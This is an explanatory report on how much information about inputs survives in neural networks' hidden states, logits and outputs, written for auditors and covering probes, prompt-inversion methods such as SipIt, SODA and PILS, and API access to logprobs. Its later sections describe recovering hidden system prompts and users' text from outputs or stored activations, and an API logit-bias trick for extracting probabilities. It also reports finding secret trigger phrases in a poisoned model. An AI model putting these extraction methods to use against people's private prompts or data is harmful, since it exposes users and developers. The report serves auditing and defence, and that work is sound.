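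The results depended on the search settings. With up to 1,000 adjustments per token and 2,000 candidates to check at the end, the method recovered 66.9% of 450 ten-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement to the larger number of candidates, but they also doubled the number of adjustments, so the two figures alone don't show how much each change contributed. Their explanation has some other support, because when the method chose the wrong token, the right one was usually not far down the list.

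On the same 100 prompts, SipIt did better and was much faster:

| Method | Prompts recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| Free vector, 2,000 candidates | 73% | 17.8 |
| Free vector, 10,000 candidates | 96% | 30.6 |
| SipIt | 100% | 0.65 |

SipIt's perfect score shows that the other method's failures were not due to missing information. Most of the tokens that method got wrong were commas and common words such as "the", "and" and "of". Słowikowski and Majewski suggest that the vectors for these tokens lie close together, and that names, technical terms and digits are easier to recover. But they report how many times the method got each token wrong without dividing by how often the token appeared, so common tokens would top the list even if all tokens were equally hard to recover.

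The method also lets an auditor tell whether a reconstruction is right without seeing the original text. After choosing a token, it runs the recovered text through the model and compares the resulting states with the saved ones. By the end of a ten-token prompt, the total error was about ten orders of magnitude larger for wrong reconstructions than for correct ones.

### Does a failed probe ever show that information is missing?

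Nikolaou and colleagues draw a strong conclusion for auditing: "if probes or inversion methods fail, it is not because the information is missing". A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from a network's hidden states. Their conclusion follows from the theorem if the property depends only on the prompt and the probe receives the exact last-token state.

Without those conditions, information can be missing. If a loan application never mentions the applicant's race, the hidden state can reveal no more about race than clues in the application do, such as a name or postcode, and a probe may fail because those clues are weak. A state from the middle of the application has no information about what comes later. Four-bit rounding can also give two prompts the same state, even though their states differed when the model ran.

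When different prompts always produce different last-token states, the state determines the prompt and therefore every property of it, such as whether it has an odd number of commas. That doesn't mean the model counted the commas, or that the answer is easier to get from the state than from the text. So this property, called injectivity, cannot show that a model detected a fact or used it in a decision.

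Injectivity also doesn't guarantee that the input can be recovered quickly. SipIt took an average of 549 seconds to recover a ten-token prompt from the 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B. At the same speed per token, a 1,000-token prompt would take about 15 hours, even with the hidden states available at every position.

In many audits, the auditor already has the prompt and learns nothing new about its contents by recovering it from the hidden states. The auditor may want to know how the model used the prompt, for example whether it identified Stevie Wonder as a step toward naming his mother. The theorem doesn't help find that step in the activations.

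Recovery is more useful when someone has kept the states but not the text. Some systems store activations to reuse them for later requests. Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that data protection rules should treat them like the original text. If a company deletes a conversation but keeps its full set of hidden states, an auditor or a thief with the model might still recover what the user wrote.

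### How a lossless network can still compress

Conklin and colleagues found that many language models compress their inputs during training. This is compatible with a proof that the hidden states lose no information about the input, because the theorem is about whether states for different inputs differ at all, while the compression estimate measures how states spread out or cluster at a coarse resolution.

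Goldfeld and colleagues drew the same distinction for small classifiers. The binned figures fell as activations clustered, although different inputs still had different activations. The distinction matters to an auditor because the exact figure measures the information SipIt can use, while the coarse one better indicates what survives noise or heavy rounding.

Nikolaou and colleagues present their theorem as a challenge to the 2017 account of learning through compression. The theorem counts against the literal version of that account, in which each layer loses information about the input, but it doesn't rule out learning through clustering. Some of their own measurements fit the clustering idea. In GPT-2 Small, the states for different continuations of a prompt varied along about 21 effective dimensions in the first layer and 16 in the last, but remained distinct.

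The distances between the closest states more than doubled over the same layers, but Von Strauss found that such growth mostly reflects larger activations overall rather than better separation of prompts. When he divided the distances by the average size of the states, the results stayed roughly level from layer to layer in the Llama and Qwen models.

He also followed a small GPT-2 model through training and measured how far each prompt's final state was from its nearest neighbour. For the 1% of prompts with the nearest neighbours, this distance stayed at about 0.2 times the average size of a state, with no steady rise or fall. But Conklin and colleagues found that even a model with 1 billion parameters did not complete the compression phase. The small GPT-2 may therefore never have compressed at all, so its stable distances are weak evidence about larger models that do compress.

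## Which details can still be read from a network's layers?

Even when a language model's hidden state determines the whole prompt, a particular fact about the prompt can be hard to extract. Auditors read activations with limited tools, such as probes, so they also need to know which details those tools can detect. Most of the evidence comes from image networks, because researchers can choose exactly which details of an image the task requires.

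### Information that a limited reader can use

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced that reader with one who has only a fixed set of prediction rules, V. Each rule f looks at a representation T and gives a probability to every possible answer to the audit question Z. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is the lowest average penalty that any rule in V can achieve:

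H_V(Z|T) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(Z|T)

H_V(Z) is the same quantity for a reader who does not see T. Usable information is the difference between the two:

I_V(T→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|T)

If V contains every possible rule, this equals ordinary mutual information.

The earlier representation holds a bit A and a second bit that is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they match. A linear reader multiplies the stored bits by weights, adds them up and turns the total into a probability for B. No choice of weights gives a lower average penalty than answering "50%" every time, so the representation gives this reader 0 bits of usable information about B, although its mutual information with B is 1 bit. If the next layer outputs whether the two stored bits differ, the same reader can get B right every time, so usable information rises to 1 bit while mutual information stays at 1 bit.

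Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a common method. With unlimited computing power, anyone who knew the public key could recover the text, so the encrypted version has as much mutual information with any fact about the text as the text itself does. A reader who cannot break the encryption gets almost no usable information from it, but gets a great deal once someone decrypts the message.

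Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. The theorem still holds, because it limits what the best possible reader could learn, and decryption does not raise that limit. Decryption only does a computation that a more limited reader could not do. A network's layers can do the same for a probe, so the probe may read a fact more easily from a late layer than from the raw pixels, even though the late layer cannot hold more information about it.

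Usable information is also easier to measure than mutual information. If the set of rules is simple enough, the error in the estimate shrinks predictably as the number of examples grows. But the estimate is an average over many cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the figure for a single case can be negative, which means the reader would have done better to ignore the representation. An auditor investigating one decision should therefore not rely on the average alone.

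### What a probe can and cannot show

An auditor trains a probe on examples with known answers and then tests it on new ones. If the probe predicts Z better than the best guess without T, the representation contains information about Z. The test result gives a minimum amount, apart from sampling error:

I(Z;T) ≥ H(Z) − (the probe's average of −log₂ p, where p is its probability for the correct answer)

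For example, if an applicant's postcode has an entropy of 2 bits and the probe's average log loss is 1.2 bits, the layer holds at least 0.8 bits of information about the postcode.

The probe may be relying on something correlated with the postcode. In the earlier bank example, income alone lets an auditor guess postcodes correctly 45% of the time instead of 25%, so a probe with that score would not show that the layer contains any information about where people live beyond what income provides.

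A probe can fail because the layer lacks the fact, because the layer holds the fact in a form that the probe's rules cannot express, or because the auditor had too few training examples. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi explain in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that some researchers prefer simple probes, so that any success is due to the representation. Others prefer the most powerful probe available, because a weak one underestimates the information in the layer.

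An auditor who wants to know whether any evidence exists should use the powerful probe. But such a probe can score well mostly because of what it learns itself, not what the network learned. For example, a good enough classifier could predict a person's race from the raw pixels of a photograph, and its success would tell the auditor nothing about the network under audit. Running the same probe on an untrained network of the same design shows how much of the score is due to training.

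Successfully reading a fact from a layer does not show that the model used it. A layer may encode an applicant's postcode even if the postcode has no effect on later layers. To test whether the model used it, the auditor has to change the part of the activations that encodes the postcode and see whether the decision changes.

### How much each layer passes on

Spiridonov and colleagues measured how much of each layer's input a simple reader could rebuild from that layer's output, in nine image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Since convolutional filters cover one small patch of a layer's input at a time, they took one patch per layer from each of 40,000 images, computed the layer's output for it, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the patch from the output. They scored the formula on patches from 8,000 other images:

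R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the patches)

An R² of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an R² of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than predicting the average patch every time. For a linear reader, R² is a form of usable information.

In seven of the nine networks, the score fell from close to 1 in the first layer with filters wider than a single position to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last such layer. MobileNetV2 fell only to 0.66, and EfficientNet-B0 ended at 0.79.

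Much of this drop depends on how many outputs a layer has. The most consistent predictor of the score was the number of independent directions in which the patches varied, divided by the layer's number of outputs. Layers with enough outputs to cover those directions scored close to 1 at any depth. Four layers of ResNet-50 with identical dimensions scored 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, and the layer that scored 0.85 had the patches that varied in the fewest directions.

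Training made little difference on average. Spiridonov and colleagues replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones and fitted the formula again, in the nine networks and four more trained on smaller images. The average difference, trained minus random, ranged from −0.103 to +0.039 and was negative in 10 of the 13 networks. Trained layers usually passed on slightly less than random ones, as the information bottleneck theory would predict, but the effect was small compared with the drop over depth. Both versions of a layer received the same patches from the trained network, so this comparison does not measure the effects of training in earlier layers.

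The scores are lower bounds, since a better method might reconstruct more. In layers with too few outputs, adding a small neural network to the linear formula raised the score, and wider networks tended to raise it further. Each reconstruction also used only one output position. In the last layers of VGG16, the filters turn a patch of 4,608 numbers into 512, but each input position contributes to nine neighbouring output positions, so a detail lost at one may survive in the others.

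A layer can score high and still lose details, because R² mostly reflects the features that vary most. A small mark on a scanned document could vanish from the reconstruction with almost no effect on the score. A high score also shows only that a layer preserved its own input, which earlier layers may already have simplified. The last layer of ResNet-18 scored 0.93 when the task had 10 classes and 0.49 when it had 100. The average gap between the two tasks was almost the same with random weights, so the difference seems to come from the layers' inputs.

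### Details the task did not need

Older experiments tested directly whether networks keep details that their task does not require. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, with no feature predicting another in the training images. They trained networks to name one feature, then trained linear probes to read the other two from the upper layers.

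The probes read the unneeded features less accurately than they did in an untrained network, but still better than chance. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, their accuracy peaked at the last convolutional layer and fell in the layers after it. Because the probes were linear, the drop shows that these features became harder to read, but doesn't show that they disappeared.

When shape and colour predicted the label equally well, the probes read colour almost perfectly from AlexNet, but in two of the upper layers they read shape less accurately than before training. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a network keeps every detail that could help with its task.

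Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether networks keep distinctions within a single label. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained ResNet-18 on the merged labels. By the end of training, the final hidden states for each label had formed a tight cluster, an effect known as neural collapse. A minimal representation would keep only the label, about 2.3 bits, and lose the extra bit needed to distinguish an airplane from a dog.

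Most of that extra bit of information remained. Each cluster contained two smaller ones, which an algorithm found without seeing the original labels. A linear probe trained on these smaller clusters sorted new images into the original ten classes with more than 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still there after 1,000 passes through the data.

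The result depended on the network and on how different the merged classes were. Yang and colleagues saw the same structure in DenseNet but not in VGG. They also trained ResNet-18 on 20 broad categories, each containing similar things. In plots of its hidden states, crabs mixed with lobsters and bicycles mixed with motorcycles, but bicycles stayed separate from buses and trains. These plots reduce each state to two numbers, so a probe on the full states might still have separated crabs from lobsters.

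Developers sometimes try to remove sensitive attributes from a network's layers. Song and Shmatikov (2019) showed in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* that networks keep such attributes when no one tries to remove them. A probe on a network trained to predict gender from photographs identified the person's race 62% of the time, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common race. Gender and race were almost uncorrelated in the data. The probe did nearly as well when the network had been trained only on faces of one race.

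They then tested two ways to censor an attribute. In adversarial training, a second network tries to predict the attribute from the representation, and the main network learns to make it fail. The other method adds a term for the attribute Z to the information bottleneck objective:

maximise I(T;Y) − βI(T;X) − λI(T;Z)

Song and Shmatikov also built a stronger probe. It learns to convert a censored representation into the one that a network trained to recognise the attribute would have produced, then predicts the attribute from the converted representation. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for an ordinary probe and the second is for this stronger one.

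| Main task | Attribute | Guessing | No censoring | Adversarial training | Information penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3%, 59.4% | 53.3%, 54.3% |
| Indoor or outdoor | Type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6%, 19.7% | 2.3%, 3.1% |
| Risk of death, from medical records | Age group | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0%, 32.6% | 26.6%, 27.1% |

Adversarial training partly hid the attributes instead of removing them, since a stronger probe recovered much of the lost accuracy. Song and Shmatikov point out that an earlier study of this method found much less leakage but used a weaker probe.

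The information penalty worked better in these three tasks. It brought a probe's accuracy at identifying the type of scene close to guessing level and lowered accuracy on the main task by only 1.6 percentage points. When the main task was identifying people, however, the penalty cut accuracy from 77% to 30%, and a probe could still often detect whether two faces came from the same photograph. Song and Shmatikov conclude that censoring cannot prevent this kind of leakage. Most of their results support this conclusion, but the scene result shows that a penalty can nearly prevent leakage of some attributes, at least against the probes they tried.

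### Between the image encoder and the language model

More recent studies test for similar losses in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and in many designs a small network called a connector converts these into vectors that a language model can process alongside text.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, studied the connectors of three such models. For each image, they used the vectors to find the most similar other images, once before the connector and once after it. Roughly half of these neighbours changed in LLaVA and Idefics2, and about 90% changed in Qwen2.5-VL.

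A change of neighbours can make the vectors better or worse for search. Li and colleagues also used the vectors to search for other photographs of the same bird species. With Qwen2.5-VL, the success rate within the top five results rose from 12% before the connector to 26% after it. It fell from 22% to 17% with LLaVA and from 31% to 25% with Idefics2.

They then trained a network to rebuild the encoder's vectors from the connector's output, one region of the image at a time. In one photograph of a row of numbers, LLaVA misread the fifth number, and the regions showing it were among the ten worst reconstructed. Across a larger set of photographs, LLaVA and Idefics2 were less accurate when the regions containing the answer were poorly reconstructed. Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear link.

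Li and colleagues acknowledge that their network may have failed to learn the reconstruction. LLaVA's connector outputs four times as many numbers as it takes in, so its size does not force any loss, while Idefics2's outputs only about 40% as many.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues report in *Encoded but Unused* (2026) that many wrong answers have a different cause. They asked two models about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. At each layer, they used a probe to turn the hidden states for the image into rankings of vocabulary words, then checked whether the correct word, such as "red", ranked above the alternatives. The image comes before the question in the models' input, so these states cannot contain hints from the question.

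The probe found the evidence for the right answer in 84% of LLaVA's errors and 70% of Qwen's. Because the probe makes mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also tested it on versions of the photographs in which the object was harder or easier to see. They used the results to derive lower bounds of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61% for Qwen, which rely on an assumption about how the probe responds to such changes.

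Making the models attend more to the object corrected 25% of the errors in which the probe had found the evidence, and 12% of the others. So a probe may detect the true colour of a traffic light in a model that answers with the wrong colour. An auditor who finds a fact in the hidden states still has to test whether it affected the output.

Models seem to learn to use an image's overall content more easily than its layout. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) measured how much an image helps a model predict the accompanying text, and how much of that help disappears when the image's pieces are shuffled. Models without a separate image encoder learned to use overall content within the first billion tokens of training, but learned to use layout slowly. The advantage of a separate encoder was almost entirely in using layout, especially in reading text within images.

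What a probe can detect also depends on where the auditor places it. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that attention can move visual information to later text positions, so a probe on the image positions alone may miss it. Outsiders usually cannot probe closed models at all. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) probed the image encoders of open models but tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models only through their answers.

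### Different images, nearly the same activations

The strongest evidence that networks lose visual detail is that images that look completely different to people can produce almost the same activations. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) call these images model metamers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

To make a matching image, researchers record a natural image's activations at one stage of a network. They then adjust the pixels of random noise step by step until its activations at that stage closely match the recorded ones. Every later stage works only from these activations, so the later stages match as well, and the network gives both images the same label.

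Feather and colleagues asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. People recognised those made from early stages, but did little better than chance on those from the latest stages, many of which still looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard image networks they tested, and two speech networks gave a similar result with sounds. Training a network on images altered to fool it made its metamers easier to recognise, but not as easy as natural images.

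Other networks also usually failed to recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers, which means that much of what a network ignores is specific to it. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this explanation, since images matched to several networks at once could look natural and recognisable. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different search method to find images that standard networks treated as equivalent. Other networks recognised these images far more often than they recognised metamers. The 2023 method therefore finds only some of the images that a network treats alike.

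A layer may still hold information about a photograph's details even when the photograph has a metamer. The activations match only approximately, so a precise enough measurement might still distinguish the two. Mutual information also depends on which inputs occur. If a system receives only real photographs, it can confuse one of them with noise without losing any information about which photograph it received. An auditor with a list of candidate photographs might still identify the right one from a late layer.

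But metamers limit what an auditor can conclude from a reconstructed image. If a photograph and a field of noise give nearly the same activations, a tool that turns those activations into a realistic picture must fill in some of the detail from general patterns in photographs. Reconstructions from early stages are more reliable, because Feather and colleagues found that metamers from those stages closely resemble the original image.

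The table sorts the details in these experiments by how well researchers could read them.

| Kind of detail | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Very different classes under one label, such as airplanes and dogs | Survives in some networks | Yang and colleagues read it from ResNet-18 |
| An object's colour, material or shape in a vision-language model | Usually survives, even when the answer is wrong | Veikherman and colleagues |
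| Race in a gender classifier | Survives, but censoring weakens it | Song and Shmatikov |
| Shape, texture or colour that the task does not need | Fades but remains readable | Hermann and Lampinen |
| Similar classes under one label, such as crabs and lobsters | Fades, judging by plots alone | Yang and colleagues |
| Type of scene after an information penalty | Fades almost to guessing level | Song and Shmatikov |
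| The exact appearance of a photograph in late layers | Fades | Feather and colleagues |
| Image details inside closed commercial models | Not tested | *Grid2Matrix* used only their answers |
| An applicant's postcode in a lending model | Not tested | None of the experiments used loan data |

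## How much can be recovered from a model's outputs alone?

The logits for a single token can hold nearly all the information in the final hidden state, including details irrelevant to the answer, while the chosen token holds very little. An auditor's chance of recovering a prompt from a model's output therefore depends mostly on how many of the logits were saved.

### From hidden state to logits to one token

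A language model's logits are W · h, where h is the rescaled final hidden state and the matrix W has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose h has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens. The 4,096 numbers in h determine all 128,000 logits, so the possible lists of logits lie in a space of at most 4,096 dimensions. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck, a name from a 2017 paper by Yang, Dai and colleagues.

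A toy model has four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, (a, b). It answers whether an object is in a picture. The number a depends on whether the object is there, and b depends on the object's colour.

| Token | Row of W | Logit | Red object, h = (3, 1) | Blue object, h = (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 0) | a | 3 | 3 |
| No | (−1, 0) | −a | −3 | −3 |
| red | (0, 1) | b | 1 | −1 |
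| blue | (0, −1) | −b | −1 | 1 |

"Yes" has the highest logit for both pictures, and the logits for "Yes" and "No" are the same in both. The logit for "red" differs, so it reveals the colour. Someone who knows W and sees only the logits for "Yes" and "red" can work out a and b, and from them the other two logits. The bottleneck also rules out some combinations of logits, such as 3 for both "Yes" and "No".

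In exact arithmetic, the step from hidden state to full logits loses nothing unless W gives two different hidden states the same logits. Softmax then loses only their overall level, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The differences between logits survive:

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

where wᵢ is the row of W for token i. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, use this to show that a model's probabilities normally give back its final hidden state. If the state has D numbers, D + 1 probabilities are enough, as long as the rows of W for those tokens are sufficiently different. Someone who doesn't know W gets a scrambled version in which each number is a fixed mixture of the originals, but a probe can learn to read that too. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had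 a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, about 4,600 probabilities would have been enough.

Most of the information loss happens when the system picks one token and discards the other numbers. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit.

### Details nobody asked about

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured what survives each stage of this narrowing in three vision-language models (Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B). They showed the models computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects, asked questions such as "Is there a blue cylinder in the image?" and told them to reply in one word. They trained linear probes to predict details of the scene from either the hidden states or the logits for the first token of the answer. They kept all questions about a given image in the same data split, so no probe was tested on an image it had trained on.

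The probes that used logits saw a fixed set of tokens, chosen because their logits had reached the highest values anywhere in the training data. The smallest set was just "Yes" and "No". For Qwen3-VL-8B, the results were:

| What the probe saw | Accuracy on the target object's colour | Accuracy on its material | Average error in the number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
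| Hidden state at the best layer | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Top 2 logits | 0.14 | 0.50 | 1.78 |
| 30 to 40 logits | 0.84 | 0.62 | 1.51 |
| About 500 logits | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| About 500 logits, with only the top 20 per answer visible | 0.48 | 0.61 | 1.55 |

The probe could read the object's colour from a few dozen logits almost as well as from the hidden state. It needed several hundred logits to do the same for the material and the number of other objects. The probe did no better than about chance on two of the four other properties of the background objects when it used Qwen's logits, though it could partly read them from Qwen's hidden states.

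The colour figure is harder to interpret because many of the questions named the colour, so a probe could score well on those by detecting the question rather than the picture. Fedzechkina and colleagues split the results by whether the question had mentioned the property. The probes did better on mentioned properties, but with about 20 logits they could also recover the unmentioned ones well. The number of other objects is clearer evidence, since no question asked about it.

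Photographs gave similar results. When Qwen was asked about something other than people, such as a bicycle, a probe on its hidden states had an accuracy of 0.94 at telling whether the photograph contained a person. A probe on about 500 logits reached 0.92, and one on the top two logits reached 0.50, the same as guessing.

The last row of the table shows a test that imitates a commercial service returning only the 20 highest logits for each answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues set every hidden logit to the lowest visible value and trained the probes again. Accuracy fell to 0.48 for colour, which is four times the guessing rate but far below the accuracy with all the logits. It fell to 0.58 for the person in the photograph. An auditor could therefore use such a service to look for patterns over many answers but could rarely rely on it for a single answer. The probes also need labelled examples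 from the same model. In two tests, they beat chance after about 100 queries and stopped improving much after about 5,000.

The final logits compared well with the tuned lens, which translates the hidden state at each layer into provisional logits and so requires access to the model's internals. Following the provisional logits for "Yes" and "No" through all of Qwen's layers gave a colour accuracy of 0.62, while the same number of final logits gave 0.85. The tuned lens did slightly better on the number of other objects, with an average error of 1.13 against 1.27.

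Fedzechkina and colleagues conclude that these outputs are not an optimal information bottleneck, because the logits also reflect a cylinder's material and the objects around it, which shouldn't affect the answer and in practice did not. They point to shortcuts around layers, the lack of any guarantee that training reaches the optimum, and the fact that a general-purpose model has no single target, since the user might next ask it to describe the cylinder. This last reason casts some doubt on the standard itself, because the material is relevant if the target includes everything the model might have to say later.

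The top two logits come much closer to the ideal. Fedzechkina and colleagues write that even these two reliably reveal whether noise had corrupted the image, which does affect the answer. But their figures for Qwen are weaker. The probe's squared error in estimating the noise level was 78% of the error from guessing, and it identified the type of noise with 0.37 accuracy, compared with 0.33 from guessing.

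### Searching for the whole prompt

An auditor who recovered the entire prompt could answer any question about its contents. SipIt recovers the prompt from the hidden states at every position, which let it confirm one token at a time. The output appears only after the whole prompt, so a method that starts from the output has to find all the tokens together.

Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, built a search algorithm for this called SODA. It works as follows:

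1. Choose a length for the unknown prompt, and fill each position with an equal blend of every token in the vocabulary.
2. Run the blends through the model and measure how far the result is from the observed output.
3. Use the gradient to adjust the blends so that this distance shrinks, then pull them slightly back towards equal shares.
4. Take the token with the largest share at each position, run that prompt through the model, and stop if its output matches.
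5. Otherwise, return to step 2. Every 50 rounds, clear the search's memory of earlier gradients, and every 1,500 rounds, start again from random blends.

Steps 2 and 3 require the model's weights. Without the pull in step 3, the success rate in one test fell from 79.5% to 20.0%.

If the auditor has only text, SODA scores each candidate prompt by

Σ [highest probability at step i − probability of the observed token at step i]

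The sum runs over the output tokens and is zero when each observed token was the model's most likely one. The method therefore assumes that the system always chose the most likely token, but many deployed systems sample tokens at random. When logits are available, a candidate has to reproduce the observed probabilities, which is a much stricter test.

Skapars and colleagues tested SODA with different amounts of output from TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. The prompts were random strings of one to three tokens, and each search ran for 1,000 rounds. The table shows the percentage of prompts recovered exactly.

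| Logits known per output token | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 0.7% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Top 1 | 1.6% | 26.1% | 69.0% |
| Top 10 | 34.7% | 86.2% | 89.3% |
| Top 100 | 91.8% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| All 50,257 | 99.9% | 98.0% | 94.1% |

One full set of logits was more useful for recovery than 100 tokens of text. Even the highest logit for each token raised the success rate from 16.7% to 69.0% with 100-token outputs.

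Some of the failures occurred because the output lacked the necessary information, and others because the search was weak. A random three-token prompt takes about 47 bits to specify, while one output token carries at most 16, so no method could reliably recover such a prompt from one token of text. SODA found prompts that fitted the token, but 98% of them were wrong. With 100 tokens of text, every match it accepted was correct, and it failed only when it found no match. The text may therefore contain more information about the prompt than the 16.7% suggests.

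In the bottom row of the table, success fell from 99.9% to 94.1% as the output grew. Extra output cannot reduce the information available, so the longer output must have made the search harder.

Success falls quickly as prompts get longer. In the next table, SODA used all the logits for one output token and ran for up to 100,000 rounds, again with random prompts.

| Model | 1 token | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
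|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 100% | 99.7% | 92.2% | 32.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 100% | 93.8% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

Natural text is easier to recover than random strings. On TinyStories-33M, SODA recovered 95.7% of story fragments of up to ten tokens, compared with 79.5% of random strings. With 100 starting points, it recovered some sentences of up to 17 tokens. But when tested on 5,000 prompts of 15 to 24 tokens containing made-up personal details, it recovered none in full and found less than 1% of the private tokens. Prompts to commercial models often run to thousands of tokens, far longer than any SODA has recovered.

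These figures reflect the quality of the search more than the information in the logits. SODA recovered 79.5% of the random strings of up to ten tokens, while the next-best published method recovered 19.7% from the same logits. A later algorithm may recover even more.

A successful search can be useful evidence. Given a poisoned model's logits, SODA found six of the secret trigger phrases that the model's makers had trained into it. SODA could also help test a claim that a particular model produced a harmful output, because it reported no false matches in the tests when it had enough logits.

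A failed search is harder to interpret, since the prompt may have had a different length or the search may have missed it. SODA finds about 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 rounds, and Skapars and colleagues infer that a failed search rules out a prompt of that length with 90% confidence. This doesn't follow, because the right confidence also depends on how likely such a prompt was before the search. If other evidence had made it almost certain, it should still be quite likely after one failed search.

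### Training a network to guess the prompt

To build a method called PILS, Nazir and colleagues ran 2 million instructions through a model, recorded the probabilities behind each token of its answers, and trained a second network to work out each instruction from those probabilities. To keep the data manageable, they used the softmax bottleneck to compress each full set of probabilities into about as many numbers as the hidden state has.

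PILS needs many probabilities for each token the target model generates, but not the model's weights. An outsider can sometimes get these probabilities through an API, the interface that lets other software use a model. Some APIs return the probability of the most likely token and let the user add a bias to any token's logit. The user can raise the bias on another token until it becomes the most likely, and the bias required gives the gap between the two tokens' original log probabilities. A provider can block this by removing the bias option.

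The table shows how often different methods recovered the exact prompt from Llama 2 Chat. The text-only method is an earlier trained network called output2prompt.

| Test prompts | Text only | Probabilities for one token | Probabilities for 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions similar to the training data | 21.1% | 24.3% | 51.1% |
| Requests for code | 16.9% | 3.2% | 60.5% |
| Opening messages from a set of chatbot conversations | 1.2% | 1.5% | 13.0% |

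If different prompts always lead to different final states, the probabilities for the first token already determine the prompt, and the probabilities for later tokens cannot add information about it. Using them still more than doubled the success rate for recovering prompts. Models tend to repeat or paraphrase parts of a prompt as they answer, which makes the same information easier for a network to extract. In one case, PILS recovered the word "afraid" once the model had written "fear".

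The code results are encouraging for auditors because PILS had not been trained on that set of prompts. It generalised badly in other respects. On a measure of shared tokens, it scored 84% on the model it had been trained on but 38% on Mistral 7B, where the text-only method scored 61%. It also scored only 34% and 38% on two collections of system prompts, the hidden instructions that a developer places before the user's message, compared with 89% on ordinary instructions.

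A trained network draws on what people usually write, so it can propose long prompts that SODA would never find. It can also propose a plausible prompt that nobody wrote. An auditor with the weights and the saved logits could run each proposed prompt through the model and reject any whose logits don't exactly match the saved ones.

Prompts are still hardest to recover when only the text of the answers is available. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to convert a model's answer into a form that the same model could use to reconstruct the prompt. This method needs the model's weights. Across eight collections of user prompts, it recovered 10.4% exactly, compared with 4.0% for output2prompt. It recovered 0.4% of system prompts when given the answers to eight different questions.

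Output2prompt did much better in Nazir and colleagues' test, but they used different prompts and far more training data, so success rates from separate papers are not directly comparable.

The meaning of a prompt is much easier to recover from a model's outputs than its exact wording. When GPT-4o judged how close Ye and colleagues' reconstructions were to the originals, they scored 74% for user prompts and 94% for system prompts. But some differences between prompts don't show up in the output text. Ye and colleagues point out that "3-1" and "1+1" both produce the answer "2", though the logits behind that answer could still differ.

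### What an auditor can do with each kind of access

Text alone can give an auditor a reasonable idea of what a missing prompt was about. It is poor evidence of the exact words, which matter when checking whether the prompt contained a malicious instruction. The auditor also cannot confirm a reconstruction without running the model. Asking the model the same question many times reveals more, because the frequency of each answer gives an estimate of its probability. Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that this makes hidden details recoverable even from a service that returns only text. For a yes-or-no question, though, many of the useful tokens may be extremely unlikely, and a token with a probability of one in a million would appear only about once in a million tries.

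An auditor who can see some of a model's logits can train a probe on them to test for particular details, such as whether a photograph contained a person. To train the probe, the auditor must be able to run the same model on inputs for which the answers are known. A positive result is stronger evidence for a claim about many cases than for a claim about one. A negative result is weak evidence that the hidden state lacked the detail, especially when the auditor has only 20 logits.

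An auditor who has the weights can run a search such as SODA and check any proposed prompt, but cannot recompute a past run's logits without the missing prompt. Recovery therefore depends on what the operator saved, even when the auditor has full access to the model. In SODA's first table, the success rate on very short prompts is 16.7% with only the output text and 99.9% with one full set of logits.

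### Which providers expose logits in late 2026?

Outsiders have less access to logits from the newest closed models than from older ones. APIs return logits as log probabilities, or "logprobs", which differ from logits only by a constant at each token position. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support logprobs. Users also cannot set its temperature, so an auditor cannot make it always choose the most likely token.

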